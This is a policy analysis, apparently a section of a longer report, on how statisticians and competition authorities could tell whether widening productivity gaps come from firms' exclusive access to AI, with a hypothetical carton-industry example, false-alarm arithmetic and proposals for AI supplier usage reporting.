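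Few rules cover AI that a developer keeps for itself. California requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the default schedule as every three months. The summaries are confidential, and because the requirement is about danger, they don't have to include the date when staff started using a model or an estimate of what the company gained. New York's law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the regulator might be able to require both. The EU's AI Act excludes research on models before they reach the market.

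Most of the pending proposals would improve the surveys, but they are mainly about jobs:

- The Census Bureau wants to repeat its longer set of AI questions and move three of them into the regular survey, on generative AI and on AI's effect on staff numbers and hiring, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).
- The AI DATA Act would require AI questions every quarter for ten years, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026). The text from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026) also calls for a yearly report that overlays industry-level survey figures on labour data. That might show whether industries with more AI are shedding jobs, but industry averages can't show which firms are pulling ahead.
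- A further bill would make listed companies report layoffs, hires and retraining due to AI within 30 days of each quarter's end, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts*. The retraining figures would help with estimates of intangible capital.

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

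### A procedure in five steps

The procedure starts when an industry's productivity gap widens by more than usual. Statisticians list the firms that were leading at the start of the period, so that a firm doesn't count as a leader only because of a lucky final year. Then the statisticians or the competition authority works through five checks.

| Step | Data | Delay | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|---|
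| Link AI use to productivity and management | Compulsory survey with a question on AI spending; management survey | 18 months to 3 years | Hidden use of AI makes its effect look small |
| Adjust for intangible capital | Staff time spent on redesign; all software and AI spending | Same as the survey | Wrong depreciation rate |
| Compare timing with access dates | Release dates, supplier contracts, first internal use | Days for public dates, months for the rest | A gain that arrives after rivals also have access looks like good management |
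| Check prices and markups | Producer prices, physical quantities, company accounts | One or two months for prices, a year for accounts | Replacing staff with AI fees looks like a higher markup |
| Look for the same firms in other sectors | Ownership records from the Economic Census | Two years or more, every fifth year | A takeover looks like a spread of AI capability |

Measuring the link between AI use and productivity requires a mandatory survey. If the Census Bureau invited all 200 firms in an industry to a voluntary survey and 10% replied, it would have 20 answers, about two of them from the leading tenth of firms. The obvious place to ask about AI is the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which already collects sales and cost data. *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) proposes asking each firm for its total spending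 on AI products and services, including subscriptions, usage fees and the cost of tools it builds. The foundation concedes that AI is getting harder to separate from other software.

The added work for firms would be small. The Census Bureau's *Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026) filing estimates about 359,000 responses a year, taking 807,000 hours in total. A five-minute question would add about 30,000 hours, or less than 4%. In 2025, however, the bureau proposed dropping its detailed question on software investment, and the adjustment for intangible capital would need that data.

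The statisticians should publish how far ahead the leaders are both before and after counting hidden capital, and check that the lead holds whether that capital depreciates at 20% or 40%.

A competition authority has to take over to collect the access dates, since no survey does. It will know the industry but not the statisticians' list of leaders, so it has to use company accounts and market research to choose which firms to question. It will probably miss some leaders, especially those that are not publicly traded. Prices can be checked on either side, because BLS already collects them from producers every month.

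In this order, the procedure is slow. If a gap widened in 2027, the productivity records would be complete around the middle of 2029. Linking them might take six months and an FTC inquiry another year, so the authority would not have an answer until the end of 2030. A firm's exclusive hold on one model could easily have ended by then. The system suits lasting leads, which matter most for competition policy. An authority with other grounds for suspicion should start with prices and access dates, which it can get within months, and use the productivity records as confirmation.

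### One industry, three causes

In a hypothetical industry of 200 cardboard carton makers, the statisticians list the 20 most productive. Over the next three years, these 20 firms' average lead in output per hour over the other 180 grows from 35% to 65% (0.30 to 0.50 in logarithms).

Part of the 0.20 comes from unrecorded investment. In the three years up to the start, the leaders had 4% of their staff redesigning work, and by the end those people were making cartons again. Switching them back to production alone raises recorded output per hour by about 0.04. The return on their redesign work is nearly the same at both dates, so 0.16 of the 0.20 remains.

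The next step is to check prices. A 17% price increase alone would have raised the leaders' sales per hour by 0.16 without changing cartons per hour. Suppose that cartons per hour rose by the full 0.16, which rules out higher prices as the explanation.

The statisticians then search the other 180 firms for ones that match the leaders in AI spending per employee, management score and change in that score. Suppose they find 15. If the leaders' gain came from something these 15 firms also have, the 15 should have gained about as much. The table shows what the statisticians would find under each cause.

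| Result after three years | Better management | Heavier use of common AI | Exclusive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the leaders' lead, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Change in the leaders' management score (scale 0 to 1) | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaders' yearly AI spending per employee (typical firm $400) | $400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gain at the 15 similar firms | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| When the lead grew | As management scores rose | About six months after each firm raised its AI spending | About six months after the leaders alone got a new model |

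The management score and AI spending can be used to distinguish better management from the two AI explanations, but not heavier use from exclusive AI, because the leaders spend $2,400 in both cases. Comparing the leaders with the 15 similar firms separates those two. The similar firms spend as much as the leaders and are managed about as well, so their gain of only 0.02 means the leaders have something the similar firms didn't get through spending or good management.

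With 15 firms, the comparison is usable but not precise. If three-year productivity growth has a standard deviation of 0.20 across firms, the estimated average gain of the 15 firms has a standard error of about 0.05. If the statisticians conclude that the AI is exclusive whenever that gain is below 0.08, halfway between zero and the full 0.16, they will be wrong about 7% of the time in each direction. With only five similar firms, they would be wrong about 19% of the time. Many industries will have few non-leading firms that match the leaders.

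A gain of only 0.02 also doesn't prove that the missing factor is AI, since it could be a patent on a folding machine. The competition authority would have to ask the leaders' AI supplier whether one of the 15 could have bought the same model at the published price, and from what date. If rivals later got an equivalent model and the lead shrank within a year, that would be strong evidence for AI, because access to the model would not shrink a lead that came from a patent.

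Suppose, finally, that six of the 20 leaders belong to two parent companies, and each parent is among the top five in four other industries. The authority then has a reason to ask the same supplier about those four industries. The shared ownership is only weak evidence about the cause of the firms' lead, since a well-run parent spreads good management as well as AI.

### False alarms

Suppose statisticians test each of the 86 manufacturing industries in the dispersion figures every year and flag any whose gap has widened by more than chance alone would produce 5% of the time. If nothing unusual is happening, they will flag an average of about four industries a year (86 × 0.05 = 4.3). If the tests are independent, the chance of a year with no false alarm is 0.95^86, or about 1%. Testing five measures in each industry would produce an average of more than 20 false alarms a year.

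A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose the gap has really widened in three of the 86 industries in a given year, by three standard errors in each.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Real cases found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5% divided by 86, or 0.06% | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 5% test, then a second 5% test on separate data | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The second test works well only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Next year's dispersion figures would be a poor choice, because many of the same plants stay in the sample for five years and may repeat their mistakes. Tax records or physical output would be better. Recessions can also widen gaps in many industries at once, but comparing each industry with the average of all 86 removes most of that effect.

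How strict the test should be depends on what follows an alarm. Four false alarms a year are acceptable if each one takes two statisticians a month of work, but not if each one leads to compulsory questions for nine companies and a year of legal fees.

### Whether AI suppliers should report usage

Records from AI suppliers would cut the measurement delay from years to weeks. OpenAI already ranks its business customers every month, and records from a few dozen suppliers could probably cover most of the AI use that is now measured by surveying hundreds of thousands of firms. The OECD wants policymakers to monitor AI markets in real time, but notes that market share data are difficult to obtain.

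The main US proposal for supplier reporting would be almost useless for measuring productivity gaps between firms. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would let AI companies voluntarily send the Department of Labor figures on the tasks people use AI for, broken down by place and age group. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, but would still arrive far sooner than data from the compulsory surveys. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that supports the bill, expects it to help people understand AI deployment and productivity gains (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). But the bill forbids data on the performance of individual employers or customers, and it doesn't cover systems that a company makes mainly for its own use. Its list of data includes neither industry nor firm size.

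Useful reports from AI suppliers would have to identify customers, and suppliers have good reasons to object. If a carton maker's use of coding agents jumps tenfold, its rivals would like to know, and a list of a supplier's biggest customers would be valuable to every competing supplier. Confidentiality contracts also bind many suppliers. These objections are strong against publishing the data or reporting it to a regulator, but much weaker against reporting it to a statistical agency, which already holds every large firm's sales and payroll data.

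Most large firms probably use several suppliers, so the agency would have to add up the suppliers' reports on each firm. Suppliers would therefore have to include each customer's tax number. Some firms buy one company's model through another company's cloud service, and both companies might report the same use. Requiring a report only from the company that invoices the customer would avoid this double counting.

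Firms could also distort the figures. A firm could stay below a reporting threshold by spreading its AI use over five subsidiaries, although the Census Bureau could recombine them because it knows who owns them. A firm could also inflate its use to impress investors by running an agent on pointless tasks. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, a billion wasted tokens would cost $2,000. That might put a small firm among the heaviest AI users in a ranking by tokens, but the firm would barely register in a ranking by spending. A firm could hide heavy use by running open-weight models on its own servers, because no supplier would have a record of it.

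On balance, AI suppliers should have to report every quarter to a statistical agency what they invoice each business customer. The agency would publish only how spending is spread within each industry. It could see within months whether spending was concentrating in a few firms, and which industries to examine first. It would learn less about unequal access, because invoices don't show what a supplier refused to sell.

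The UK and the EU may not need new laws for this. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the UK's statistics office require data from all but small companies, and a 2024 amendment to EU law allows statistical offices to request data from private companies. The US would need legislation to make reporting compulsory. The Census Bureau has at least considered a suitable channel, a programme for businesses to send it direct digital data feeds, and has invited comments on it, according to The Census Project's *September 2025 Census Project Update* (2025).

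### What a warning could justify

Suppose the statisticians have confirmed ten widened gaps, and exclusive AI caused one of them. The comparison with 15 similar firms attributes a gap to exclusive AI in 93% of the cases where that is the cause and in 7% of the cases where it isn't. On average, it will make 0.93 correct attributions and 0.63 mistaken ones, so about 60% of the gaps it attributes to exclusive AI will really be caused by it.

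That is enough to justify compulsory questions to the leading firms and their AI suppliers about contracts, refusals to sell and access dates. It also justifies an extra survey of the industry and a closer look at any merger between its leaders. It isn't enough to justify forcing a company to share a model, fining it or breaking it up, and having better AI than one's rivals isn't illegal in any of the three jurisdictions. An order to share a model would need evidence that rivals can't get an equivalent, that the advantage is likely to last and that wider access would be safe.

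A lack of warnings would justify even less, because industry statistics barely capture what a developer gains from its own models. Regulators should therefore ask the leading developers every quarter when their staff began using each new model and when customers got access, even if no statistic has changed.
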